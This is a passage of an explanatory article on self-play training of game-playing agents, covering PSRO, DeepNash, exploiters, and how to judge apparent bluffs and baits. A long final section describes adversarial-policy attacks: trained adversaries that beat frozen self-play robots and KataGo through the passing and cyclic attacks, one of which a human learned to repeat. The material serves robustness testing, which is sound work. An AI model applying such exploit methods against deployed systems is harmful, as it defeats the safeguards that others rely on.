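| Population | Equilibrium within the population | Best response in the full game | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
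| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | Any move | 0 |

When no response scores above zero, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game and the algorithm can stop. Reaching this point takes three rounds, while fictitious play needs thousands to get close. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO with exact best responses always reaches an equilibrium eventually, but it may have to add a vast number of policies first.

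Filling in the table of results also takes many games. A population of 900 agents has about 405,000 pairs, so playing 100 games per pair would take about 40 million games and still leave a standard error of up to five percentage points on each win rate. The developer also ends up with a mixture of agents to release rather than a single one. DeepMind handled this in the earlier AlphaStar league by choosing the agents for its professional matches at random from the league's equilibrium mixture.

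*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) notes that a league trains its main agent to beat every agent in the population, while PSRO trains against a subset chosen by game theory. An equilibrium mixture may give no weight to a specialist that beats one policy but loses to the rest. The mixture still won't lose to that specialist on average, but a single policy taken from it might.

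### Reaching equilibrium without a league

Another approach is to stop the agent from changing its strategy so abruptly. DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, does this for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces.

DeepNash gives each player a *reference strategy* and subtracts a penalty from its reward for moving away from it. Suppose the reference in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, and the opponent plays this same mixture. Paper then scores ¼, rock 0 and scissors −¼. Without a penalty, the best response is to play paper every time. With one, the best probability for each move a is

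π(a) ∝ ρ(a)e^(u(a)/λ)

where ρ(a) is its probability in the reference strategy, u(a) is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the player moves from 25% paper to only about 32%.

The opponent has a penalty too, so the two strategies settle at a stable point instead of cycling. Because the penalties change the rewards, this point isn't an equilibrium of the original game, so DeepNash uses it as the next reference strategy and repeats the process. In the exact form of the method, the current strategy converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, not just the average of past strategies.

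DeepNash won 84% of its Stratego games against expert human players on an online platform. This win rate doesn't show how close the agent came to equilibrium, and Stratego is much too large to calculate the agent's exploitability.

### Costs and guarantees

| Method | What the developer has to train | Guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | One agent | Equilibrium only if both sides see everything and each answer is exact |
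| OpenAI Five's mixture | One agent, with stored checkpoints | None |
| Fictitious play | A best response to the whole history, every round | The average strategy approaches equilibrium |
| AlphaStar's league | Main agents and exploiters together | None |
| PSRO | A new policy every round, plus games between all pairs | Equilibrium, if best responses are exact and the mixture is the population's equilibrium |
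| DeepNash | One agent, through a series of reference strategies | Equilibrium, in the method's exact form |

Neural network training is never exact, so in large games even the stronger guarantees in the table are mainly a reason to expect good results. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's games on the public ladder don't directly measure how exploitable it would be if people could play it repeatedly. After watching the final version play, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

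The league's 12 agents each used 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, or almost 17,000 processor-days in total. Smaller teams can't simply scale this down. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league in which a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days at the original length. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, especially as the main agent improved. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes a way to train exploiters with less data.

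Adding past versions takes comparatively few resources, so it makes sense to start there. Exploiters are worth adding when strategies in the game strongly counter one another, or when testers keep finding ways to beat an agent that easily beats all its old versions.

### Exploiters in cooperative games

The games discussed so far have been zero-sum. In a cooperative game, both players get the same reward, and an exploiter that tries to lower its partner's reward can do so just by refusing to help. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

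Suppose two players each choose red or blue, and both score 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. One of them can also end the game, in which case both lose 1 point. If that player is trained to lower its partner's score, it will always end the game, and the partner can't learn anything because neither colour would improve its score.

Lauffer and colleagues require the exploiter's strategy to be a best response to at least one strategy its partner might play. The exploiter therefore can't end the game, since choosing a colour is always better. It can still pick blue when its partner always picks red, because blue is the best response to a partner who picks blue. The partner then learns to pick each colour at random half the time, and scores ½ on average with any reasonable player.

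Rational Policy Gradient enforces this rule with an extra agent called a *manipulator*. The exploiter trains only to score as well as it can with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in ways that lead the exploiter to strategies that fail with the real partner. To train the manipulator, the algorithm calculates how the manipulator's play will change the exploiter's next update. The developer discards the manipulator after training.

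The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the partner the method found. The agent had learned to play with both cooks moving clockwise round the kitchen, and its new partner went the other way. Older methods for finding incompatible partners had produced cooks that stood in front of the plates so that nobody could finish a dish.

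In a coin-collecting game, Lauffer and colleagues measured how well fixed agents performed against two versions of the attack. The first searches for partners with which the agent scores badly. The second also requires that another agent score well with those partners.

| How the agent trained | Reward at the end of training | Under attack A | Under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
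| With an ordinary exploiter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a rational exploiter using A | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| With a rational exploiter using B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent looked almost perfect under attack A but failed under attack B, so a developer who tried only attack A would have missed the weakness. The ordinary exploiter sabotaged the game, which left its partner with nothing to learn from. The games were small and the partners were AIs. Calculating how one agent's play affects another's learning also takes a lot of computation. In two-player zero-sum games, the method does not change the training objective, because hurting the opponent is already rational.

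### Training against weak opponents

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent to exploit weak opponents while staying competitive against equilibrium play. It trained against a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of older checkpoints, and a set of hand-written weak players. These included a "maniac" that almost always raises and a "folder" that nearly always gives up its hand. The agent also had a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it could work out how that opponent played.

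Murgoci and colleagues used Leduc poker and the even simpler Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. They measured winnings in big blinds, the standard unit of betting, and tested the agent with and without access to its record of earlier hands.

| Game and opponents | With the record | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, weak players from training | 1.10 per hand | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new weak players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
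| Kuhn, weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new weak players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An agent trained only in a league won about 0.5 per hand against the familiar weak players in Leduc, roughly as much as AlphaExploitem without its record. Weak training opponents therefore seem to help mainly when the agent can tell them apart, because otherwise it must use one strategy against every opponent.

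The researchers also played AlphaExploitem against a calculated equilibrium strategy in both games. In Leduc, AlphaExploitem and the league-only agent both came close to breaking even. This result doesn't show that AlphaExploitem is hard to exploit, because always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against equilibrium play and is easy to exploit. Training a best response to AlphaExploitem would be a better test.

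That test matters because the agent adapts to how its opponents play. None of the weak players in the evaluation adapted to the agent, although one switched between maniac and folder every 50 hands. A human could play like a maniac until the agent adjusted, then change style to exploit it.

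## Judging odd behaviour: fault, bluff or good play

On 9 August 2017, OpenAI tested the newest version of its one-against-one Dota 2 bot about three hours before it was due to play Arteezy, one of the game's best players. The bot lost a lot of health during the first wave of computer-controlled troops, and according to OpenAI, the team considered rolling back to an earlier version. Then they noticed that the rest of its play was excellent, and that losing health baited other bots into attacking.

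They kept the new bot but had Monday's version play the first wave. Going back to Monday's version entirely would have brought back the weakness to early magic wands that Pajkatt had exploited. They finished joining the two versions twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived, and the combined bot beat him 10–0. The bot then learned to counter the bait through further self-play, which made the stopgap unnecessary.

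OpenAI doesn't report win rates with and without the bait, so we don't know how much it helped against other bots, or whether it would have failed against Arteezy, who never faced it. Nor does the fact that the problem disappeared prove that the behaviour was a bait, since more training can also remove an ordinary mistake. The bot's reward for health does support the team's explanation. Losing health immediately lowered that reward, so training would probably have discouraged the habit if nothing made up for the loss.

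### Why a bait can work on copies and fail on others

A bait pays only if the opponent is likely enough to take it. Suppose it raises the bot's chance of winning by 20 percentage points when the opponent attacks and lowers it by 10 points when the opponent stays back. If the opponent attacks with probability p, the average change is

20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10

so the bait is worthwhile when p is above one third. Against copies that attack 80% of the time, it adds 14 points. Against a professional who attacks 10% of the time, it costs 7.

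If a self-play agent tends to attack a weakened enemy, so do its current opponents, which are copies of it, and training can find a way to exploit this. Once the copies learn to stay back, p falls and the bait stops working. This may take longer if the agent also trains against old checkpoints, because some of them will still attack.

A professional might also have taken the bait, but the team couldn't tell from games between bots. With three hours left, avoiding the risk made sense.

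### A bluff that a good player has to make

Some deception is correct play against any opponent. Kuhn poker is small enough to show this exactly. Two players each put in 1 chip and get one card from a deck of a King, a Queen and a Jack. The first player checks or bets 1 chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. If both check, the higher card wins 1 chip. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose 1 chip, or call, and then the higher card wins 2 chips.

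Suppose that after a check, the second player always bets a King, never bets a Queen, and bets a Jack with probability b. Betting the Jack is a bluff, because the Jack can't win if the first player calls. Now put yourself in the place of a first player who has checked a Queen and faces a bet. The other card was equally likely to be the King or the Jack, so after the bet it is the Jack with probability b/(1 + b). Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for an average of

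(−2 + 2b)/(1 + b)

Folding always gives −1. The two choices are equally good when

(−2 + 2b)/(1 + b) = −1

which gives −2 + 2b = −1 − b, or b = 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often than that, the first player should fold every Queen. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player should call with every Queen. Only at one third does the first player gain nothing by switching.

In equilibrium, the second player also calls a bet with every King and one Queen in three, and folds every Jack. Suppose a developer dislikes the bluff and removes it but leaves the rest of this strategy unchanged. The table shows the most chips the first player can win on average with each card.

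| First player's card | Second player bluffs one Jack in three | Second player never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 |
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Average over all hands | −1/18 | +1/18 |

The whole difference comes from hands where the first player holds the Queen. If the second player never bluffs, a bet always means a King, so the first player folds and loses 1 chip, while a check always means a Jack, and the first player wins 1. The second player goes from winning 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18.

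Bluffing too often is even worse. If the second player bets every Jack, the first player can win 1/6 of a chip per hand. A developer who sees an agent bluff should therefore measure how often it bluffs over many hands.

### Bluffs in Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces that the opponent can't identify. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both and usually remove the lower-ranked one. The 10 is the strongest, but the Spy can capture it. The Scout, a 2, is among the weakest.

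*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes three bluffs by DeepNash, the DeepMind agent that learned by moving through a series of reference strategies. In one game, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, as a player with a 10 might do. The human opponent led the Scout next to their Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost it. In another game, DeepNash moved an unrevealed 10. The opponent apparently took it for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8, and lost the 8. In the third bluff, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as if the Scout were a Spy. This allowed DeepNash to capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later.

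DeepNash also made moves that look like oversights. It once gave zero probability to capturing a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another game, which it went on to win, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but its network still rated the position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a win rate of about (1 + 0.403)/2 ≈ 70%. The opponent had already revealed their 10, their 9 and several other strong pieces, while all of DeepNash's remaining pieces were still hidden.

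Words such as "bluff" describe how these moves look to a person. DeepNash was trained only to win, and it could have learned to move a Scout this way without representing what the opponent believes. The examples also come from a few selected games, so they can't show whether DeepNash bluffs at the right rate.

A later agent gives better evidence that unpredictable play holds up against people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win. During development, reducing too quickly a setting that encourages random play made the agent predictable and often easy to exploit. The researchers' agent for Barrage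 Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing and *sandbagging* (making a strong position look weak), beat three of the four top-ranked players.

### Changing the opponent and blocking the behaviour

A developer can test whether a habit is a fault by comparing the agent's win rate with and without it against several kinds of opponents.

| Effect on win rate against current copies | Effect against other opponents | Likely explanation |
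|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Raises it | Good play |
| Raises it | Lowers it | A trick that works only on copies |
| Lowers it | Raises it | A trick that copies have learned to counter |
| Lowers it | Lowers it | A fault |

A developer can block a habit by forbidding an action or by letting another version play part of the game. OpenAI's stopgap used the second method, so the team already had bots with and without the habit to compare. A few hundred games against old checkpoints and unrelated programs would have shown whether the bait was a fault, a bluff or good play. Old checkpoints alone wouldn't have been enough, because they may have shared a tendency to attack a weakened enemy.

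DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against eight other Stratego programs, none of which were used in its training. These results reflect the whole strategy, so they can't show what the bluffs contributed.

Blocking can also make a useful behaviour look worthless. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player always checks, then calls a bet with every King and one Queen in three. If the second player bets a Jack against this strategy, they lose 2 chips when the first player holds the King and break even on average when the first player holds the Queen, since (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0. The overall average is −1, the same as for checking the Jack. A developer who removed the bluff and tested against this fixed opponent would measure no change, however many hands they played. Removing the bluff does harm only when the opponent can adapt. The developer should therefore also train a new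 opponent against each version and compare how much the two opponents win.

A drop in win rate after a behaviour is blocked can also be misleading. The agent learned the rest of its strategy together with that behaviour, so it may play badly only because it has never practised playing without it. Training the agent further with the behaviour still blocked would show how much of the drop remains.

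These comparisons need more games when good play involves randomness. Sokota and colleagues chose a 20-game series partly because competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess. For Barrage Stratego, where luck matters more, they used series of 50 games.

### Replaying the same position

Another test is to load the position just before the odd move and play it out many times, half with that move and half with the most natural alternative. Every game then starts from the same position, so the tester needs fewer games to detect an effect. The tester also learns whether the move itself was bad or the agent was already losing.

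Ataraxos does something similar before every move. A second network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then tries each candidate move with many of these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 moves, and averages its estimates of the resulting positions. This took about 1.26 seconds per move in the games against Niemeijer.

A tester should vary the hidden information in the same way. If the real pieces or cards stay fixed, a bluff looks good or bad depending on whether one opponent happened to fold or call.

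The result of a replay also depends on who plays out the rest of the game. Ataraxos uses its own network for both sides, so its estimates describe games against copies of itself, whoever the real opponent is. If OpenAI had replayed the first wave this way, the bait would have looked good, because copies of the agent attacked it. The tester should repeat the replay with other programs or people playing the opponent's side.

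Even then, a replay isn't enough to fully judge a bluff. Sokota and colleagues point out that in games with hidden information, the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done in other situations. When the second player bets with a Jack, opponents become more likely to call that player's bets with a King, and a replay of the Jack hand doesn't include that benefit.

### Asking expert players

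Some odd behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows the game very well. Sumail, whom OpenAI calls the top one-against-one player, noticed that the 2017 bot cast its "raze" spells from out of the enemy's sight. Doing so denies the enemy wand charges, but to someone who doesn't know this, it looks like a pointless preference for certain positions.

If wand charges are the reason the bot chooses these positions, it should choose them less often against an enemy without a wand. This is easy to test, but OpenAI reports no such test. Staying out of sight also has other advantages, so the habit may have had more than one cause.

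Experts are less reliable when a strategy is new to them. Libratus, a poker program, beat champion players in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that these weren't part of top-level play at the time, so a panel of professionals might well have called them a mistake. The professionals who played OpenAI's bot on Monday 7 August all agreed that Sumail would work out how to beat it. On Thursday he lost 6–0 to a newer version and called it unbeatable, although he won two of three games against Wednesday's version.

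It helps to ask experts for a reason as well as a verdict. For example, DeepNash sometimes leaves its Flag without the usual protection of Bombs, although losing the Flag loses the game. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked with the DeepMind team, thinks this is right if done only occasionally, because it makes the Flag harder to find late in the game. A developer can check whether DeepNash meets that condition by counting how often it leaves the Flag unprotected.

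People can also test an odd strategy by trying it themselves. OpenAI's semi-professional tester surprised Arteezy with a strategy he had learned from the bot, and Arteezy recalled that another player had once used it against him. The strategy was uncommon, but it clearly worked against people as well as copies of the bot.

Comments from many players can reveal a style that no single move shows. Early in training, OpenAI Five sought large group fights and won quickly if it got ahead. If its opponents avoided these fights, it fell behind and could not recover. Berner and colleagues say that this style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. The final agent attacked with badly wounded heroes more readily than people do. The team thought it judged these risks very well, though the attacks might look reckless.

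### Reading the agent's predictions

An agent's actions often fit more than one explanation. A hero that hits a tower may be trying to destroy it, or may just be doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. To help tell these apart, Berner and colleagues added small networks to OpenAI Five that used its internal state to predict whether the team would win, whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building, and how each hero would rank in wealth within the team.

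Training these outputs was awkward because OpenAI Five learned from 30-second pieces of a match, most of which end long before anyone has won. The training target for the win prediction was 1 for a win or 0 for a loss in the last piece, and the network's own prediction at the end of the piece in every earlier one. Over many rounds of training, the result therefore influenced predictions further and further back, to the beginning of the match. Training the outputs for buildings and wealth did not change the rest of the network, so a developer can add outputs like these without affecting how the agent plays.

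In the first game against the world champions, two heroes attacked a tower, and their predicted chance of helping to destroy it rose. Human players then chased them away, and the predicted chance fell to zero. Computer-controlled troops destroyed the tower half a minute later. The changes in the predictions are consistent with the heroes trying to destroy the tower and then giving up.

The building predictions aren't probabilities, because they give less weight to later events, over a horizon of about two minutes. A building that is certain to fall in two minutes gets about 0.37, the same as one with a 37% chance of falling immediately. A low value could therefore mean that the building is unlikely to fall or that it will fall later.

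The win prediction is closer to a true probability. OpenAI (2018) reports its values before three games against a strong human team. OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning was 95% in the first game, which human observers thought was about even, and 76.2% in the second. It won both. In the third game, the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for OpenAI Five, and the prediction was 2.9%. The prediction rose to 17% during the game, but OpenAI Five lost. Three games are far too few to check whether the percentages are accurate.

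If the agent seems to be baiting its opponent, the developer can watch its win prediction while it takes damage. If the prediction falls sharply, the agent has probably made a mistake. If it holds steady, similar situations have usually turned out well in training. But most of those games were against copies of the agent, so the prediction could stay high for a bait that no human would take. The prediction also depends on the agent's skill. OpenAI Five gave the hero Earthshaker a lower value than people do because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities.

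### Finding plans inside the network

By 2024, researchers could read some agents' plans without training the agents to report anything. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to read and change a Sokoban agent's plan. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal state so that it represented the long route as the plan.

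| Route the researchers changed | Agent took the long route | Same change in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's path | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Changing the plan changed what the agent did, so the probes must have detected something the agent used, which their ability to predict behaviour couldn't show on its own.

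Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where a similar agent stores its plan. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, are active at the squares from which the agent will move or push a box in a given direction. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers changed the channels for both box and agent movement, the agent made the move they wanted 88.1% of the time. Changing only the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The team found the same structure in four other networks.

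Sokoban has no opponent, so chess is a closer match for self-play. Leela Chess Zero learned chess by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that its network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies a lot between positions.

However, a plan inside the network doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer. In thousands of chess puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was different. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quieter move. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7%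 of these puzzles. They studied the network without Leela's usual search, which could correct some of these errors.

The same experiment suggests an easy check for faults. Leela's network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles that estimate was better after the right move than after the move the network chose. If an agent's own estimate is worse after an odd move than after an alternative, the odd move is more likely to be a mistake than part of a hidden plan. Before relying on this check, the developer should measure how often the estimate favours a different move when the chosen move is correct.

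None of this work looked for a bluff or a bait. To confirm a bait, a developer would need to find a representation of the opponent's expected attack in the agent's network before the attack happened, then show that removing that representation made the agent stop offering the bait.

Working out an agent's goal is harder than working out its next moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a simple grid. Probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the agent's actions broadly matched this map. But the experimenters knew what to look for because they had set the goal, and a developer facing an unexplained habit doesn't have that advantage.

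In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers failed, the researchers argue, because networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways. The Sokoban results came from a network's activity during play rather than its raw parameters, so this failure doesn't contradict them. But a probe that works on one agent may not work on the next, so a developer should check it again after each major round of training.

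## Searching for weaknesses with human testers and trained adversaries

OpenAI let people try to beat its one-on-one Dota 2 bot by any means possible at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2017. They played more than 1,000 games. Some players found ways to win, which OpenAI sorted into three kinds.

One was creep pulling. Creeps are the computer-controlled troops that regularly set out from each base. A player would wait behind the bot's outer towers, attract its creeps as they appeared, and run. After repeating this, the player had dozens of creeps chasing them around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell to attrition.

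Other players bought an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start of the game. They used this speed to kill the bot early, then had to use the resulting advantage to kill it again.

The last exploit took a lot of skill. Several strong players killed the bot at level one by hitting it with three to five "raze" spells in quick succession.

OpenAI says the bot gets confused in situations very different from those it has seen. It doesn't explain each exploit separately, but we can make reasonable guesses. The bot trained with only a few dozen approved item builds, so it may never have met an opponent with those two items. Creep pulling needed no special items, but a copy of the bot was unlikely to discover it because the shaped reward included health and killing creeps. A copy that wandered behind enemy towers would have given up both for a long time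 before the tower fell. The razes are harder to explain, because every copy had the same spell. Perhaps the copies rarely attacked so accurately that early, so the bot had little practice at surviving such attacks.

These players could beat the bot without being better than it at ordinary Dota. They needed only one idea that worked, and they played enough games to try many that didn't. If one game in 300 involves a particular trick, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 games is about 96%. But OpenAI doesn't report how many games the players won, so we can't tell how easy the bot was to exploit.

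Playing more games won't reveal a weakness if no player thinks of the trick that exploits it. Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its two serious weaknesses before the team trained programs to look for them.

### How to train an adversary

The developer first freezes the victim so that it stops learning. For the adversary, the victim is then part of the game's rules. If the adversary takes action a in situation s, the next situation depends on s, a and the victim's reply, which comes from a fixed policy. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can work on. Because the victim never adapts, the two agents can't cycle endlessly through counter-strategies as they could in rock-paper-scissors.

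The developer then has the adversary play many games against the victim and rewards the adversary for winning. The adversary trains only on its own moves. In normal self-play, both sides' moves are useful examples, but here training on the victim's moves would teach the adversary to imitate the player it is supposed to exploit.

It helps to start the adversary from a random network instead of a copy of the victim. A copy would probably become a slightly stronger player of the same kind, while a random network has no learned style of play and may reach situations the victim has never encountered.

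### The robots that won by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against random past versions of their opponents. These robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

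In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to reach a line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while a blocker trained as an adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They left both policies unchanged.

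| Blocker | Blocker's win rate when the runner can see it | When the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but let it win 99% of games against the adversary, where it had previously lost most of them. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, and hardly obstructed it physically.

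Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have had this effect, using one that moved at random and another that didn't move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% in some penalty shoot-outs. So in most of the games, being unfamiliar wasn't enough to beat the victims, and training had found particular positions that they handled badly.

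The attack didn't always work well. In humanoid sumo, where an adversary loses if it falls over, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

Adversaries did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues think this is because only 15 of the numbers the victim observed described the adversary's joints, compared with 24 for humanoids. But four legs may also make a robot harder to topple, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

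### The attack on KataGo

None of those robots was superhuman, and small errors can make a two-legged robot lose its balance. Go is a harder test of the method because its moves are discrete and KataGo is much stronger than any human.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but couldn't see the network's parameters. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has at least this much access. During the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

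The adversary used an AlphaZero-style search, but whenever the look-ahead reached KataGo's turn, the search sampled a move from KataGo's network. On the adversary's own turns, it chose moves to explore in the usual way. In ordinary self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Using the adversary's network to predict KataGo's moves would give the wrong replies.

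This method treats KataGo as if it didn't search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's look-ahead, which is more accurate but takes much more computation. If the adversary examines 600 positions and KataGo uses 4,096 visits, a single move could require about 600 × 4,096 ≈ 2.5 million evaluations.

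An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at first and learn slowly, so it started against early KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones when its win rate passed 50%. It also learned to predict things such as which player would control each point on the board, which gave it some useful training even from lost games.

#### The passing trick

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass before removing the adversary's stray stones. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

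This attack took only 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo stopped losing to it with just 32 visits per move.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary against this version. The first adversary lost every game against it, but the new one found a much more serious weakness. A developer who stopped testing after the first adversary could have missed this weakness and concluded that KataGo was safe as long as it looked ahead.

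#### The cyclic attack

In a typical game, the new adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90% before move 10. The adversary then makes a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly encircles the ring from outside, using the "dead" stones as part of the trap.

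In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring of stones with a move that a person with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole group. For most of such a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests.

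| KataGo's visits per move | Early passes barred? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so each could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the adversary clearly still won most of the time.

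More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves. The researchers took ten positions in which it had played the losing move with 1,600 visits, and it found a good move in eight of them when given 500,000 visits. But against versions that searched more, the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it didn't find a correct move even with a billion.

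David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop round and connect to themselves. These groups are very rare, so the programs got little practice with them in self-play. His explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has worked out exactly what goes wrong inside the network. The researchers found a few parts of one layer that responded very differently when a single stone was changed to break a ring.

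The strategy tends to either win or lose by a wide margin. In the ten sample games at 4,096 visits published in *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of the estimated minimum for KataGo's own training. It needed only about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Each game took a lot of compute because KataGo had to search more and more deeply, up to 131,072 visits per move.

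#### Other programs, and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

A person could adapt the attack better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based bot on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. With the same method, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and others have since beaten several more programs.

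Keeping an agent private may not protect it, because an attacker can find a weakness in a public program, learn to exploit it from the game records, and try it on a private agent whose network they cannot query. Later defences stopped the original attack, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, a summary by the researchers, describes new attacks that beat those defences.

#### Losing to beginners

The cyclic adversary that beat KataGo is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and also easily beat the passing adversary. The team ran the cyclic adversary on a public server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

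In these games, the adversary modeled its human opponents as if they played like KataGo, which may have made it look a little weaker than it is. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary didn't transfer well even between different KataGo checkpoints.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human experts, yet the adversary loses to human novices. These losses are important evidence that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being the better player. If it were simply the better player, its wins would show the developer that KataGo can improve, but not where it is weak. Any developer who trains an adversary should run a similar check by playing it against some weak, unrelated opponents.

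### What a successful attack proves

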